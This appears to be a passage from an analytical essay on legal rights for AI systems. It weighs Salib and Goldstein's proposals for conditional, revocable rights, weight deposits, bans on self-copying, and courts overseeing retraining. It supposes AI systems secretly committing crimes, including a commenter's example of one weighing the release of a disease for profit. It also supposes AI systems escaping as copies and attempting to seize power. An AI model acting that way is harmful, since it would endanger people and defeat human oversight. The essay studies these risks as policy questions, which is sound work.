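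It is also unclear who would hold the right. Salib and Goldstein leave open how to count AI systems and suggest that copies with the same goals may amount to a single actor. On that view, a developer could delete all but one copy without harming the holder. If each copy were a separate holder, the developer could create a thousand new holders overnight, all trained to agree with it. South Africa's government did dilute the Cape's African and Coloured vote, but governments could not change an electorate nearly as fast.

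A law could make this kind of revocation harder by, for instance, requiring developers to deposit a copy of the system with an outside custodian and to get a court's approval before retraining it. It could also let a guardian sue on the system's behalf. These safeguards all depend on an outside enforcer and on technical tests that can show what a round of training changed.

### Rights that are meant to be revocable

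Many people would feel safer if legal rights for AI systems were easy to revoke, even though this weakens the promise of those rights. An AI system with money could buy weapons, computing power or political influence, and people would want to be able to undo the grant if it turned out to be a mistake.

Salib and Goldstein propose that the law should recognise an AI system's contracts, property and claims only while the system refrains from using its resources to become more able to harm people. It could not improve its own abilities without human oversight, or invest in weapons or political influence. It might also have to report how it used its computing time and give regulators a copy of its weights. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems any right to reproduce, since a system can copy itself in moments. Penalties would have to be harsh, because even a breach that did no immediate harm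 might bring the system closer to a point where nobody could control it.

They argue that only the rights make such duties possible. A system that expects its owner to delete it has nothing more to lose, so the threat of a fine can't deter it. Once it has property and contracts, a court can take away a little for a small offence and more for a large one.

A commenter on *Consider granting AIs freedom* denied that this would remove the incentive to cheat. He argued that whatever the law prohibits, a capable system will look for ways to do it undetected if it would gain by doing so. For example, he thought property rights would not stop a system that would double its wealth if the people managing a contract fell ill and died, and that thought it had a 40 percent chance of being caught if it released a disease. He added that most people follow the rules partly because they want to fit in, and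 that nobody should expect AI systems to share this trait.

The essay's author replied with the example of a system whose only goal is to produce paperclips. If it were about as capable as a human, theft and fraud would put it at risk of deactivation, while lawful ownership would let it buy and make paperclips openly. The author conceded that some systems would have goals that no legal order could accommodate, but expected them to be rare. The two disagree mainly about how often a capable system would benefit from committing a crime in secret. That depends on the quality of policing, which rights alone do not improve. The author also accepted that rights and technical controls could be used together.

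Letting a court withdraw rights when an AI system breaks a condition is different from letting the government cancel them at will. If the conditions are clear in advance, an AI system can keep its rights by obeying them, and outsiders can see whether the government has followed them too. But a government can also use conditions to take rights back, as France did in 1850 with a law that added to the convictions for which a man lost his vote. A legislature that could add conditions whenever it liked could come close to repealing the rights.

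The duty to hand over a copy of the weights would help regulators check what a system could do and shut down copies that escaped. But it would also give the government the means to copy or retrain the system, and the government might one day want to end the system's rights.

Salib and Goldstein do not expect rights to stop people from acting in an emergency. They think that if AI systems tried to seize power and failed, people would probably agree that it was no longer safe to share the world with them, and would override their rights. They consider this less troubling than overriding human rights, because the purpose of granting AI systems rights was to keep people safe. On this view, the grant could be undone, contrary to what some critics fear, but a well-behaved AI system could also lose its rights because of what a different system did.

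Some proponents of legal rights for AI systems want governments to grant them early, before the systems become dangerous. Humans would then be giving up something they could have kept by force, so the grant should be evidence that they mean to cooperate. But a grant that humans could freely cancel would be much weaker evidence. It would be more convincing if they also gave up some means of cancelling it, but then revocation would offer less safety.

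In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory the crowd is strong only briefly, but Salib and Goldstein expect AI systems to start weak and grow stronger. In the early years people would have no need to grant the systems rights and little to fear from revoking them. They would also have a motive to act against the systems before they grew too strong. Salib and Goldstein call this a Thucydides trap, after the Greek historian who blamed a war on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens. They argue that it makes protective rights not credible, but that private-law rights would avoid the problem because trade would be profitable. That is least certain while the systems are still weak enough for a developer to replace.

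If AI systems had a share in political power, they could vote against repealing their rights. Forethought's *liberalism forever*, a summary of a podcast episode about democracy and advanced AI, mentions the idea of giving the vote to AI systems with values of their own, as an alternative to handing all decisions over to them. Salib and Goldstein make no firm recommendation on political rights. They point out that if politics is mostly a contest over public money, giving AI systems the vote would be another transfer that people had reason to regret. Any developer that could retrain its systems would also control their votes, more completely than Chilean landlords controlled the votes of their workers.
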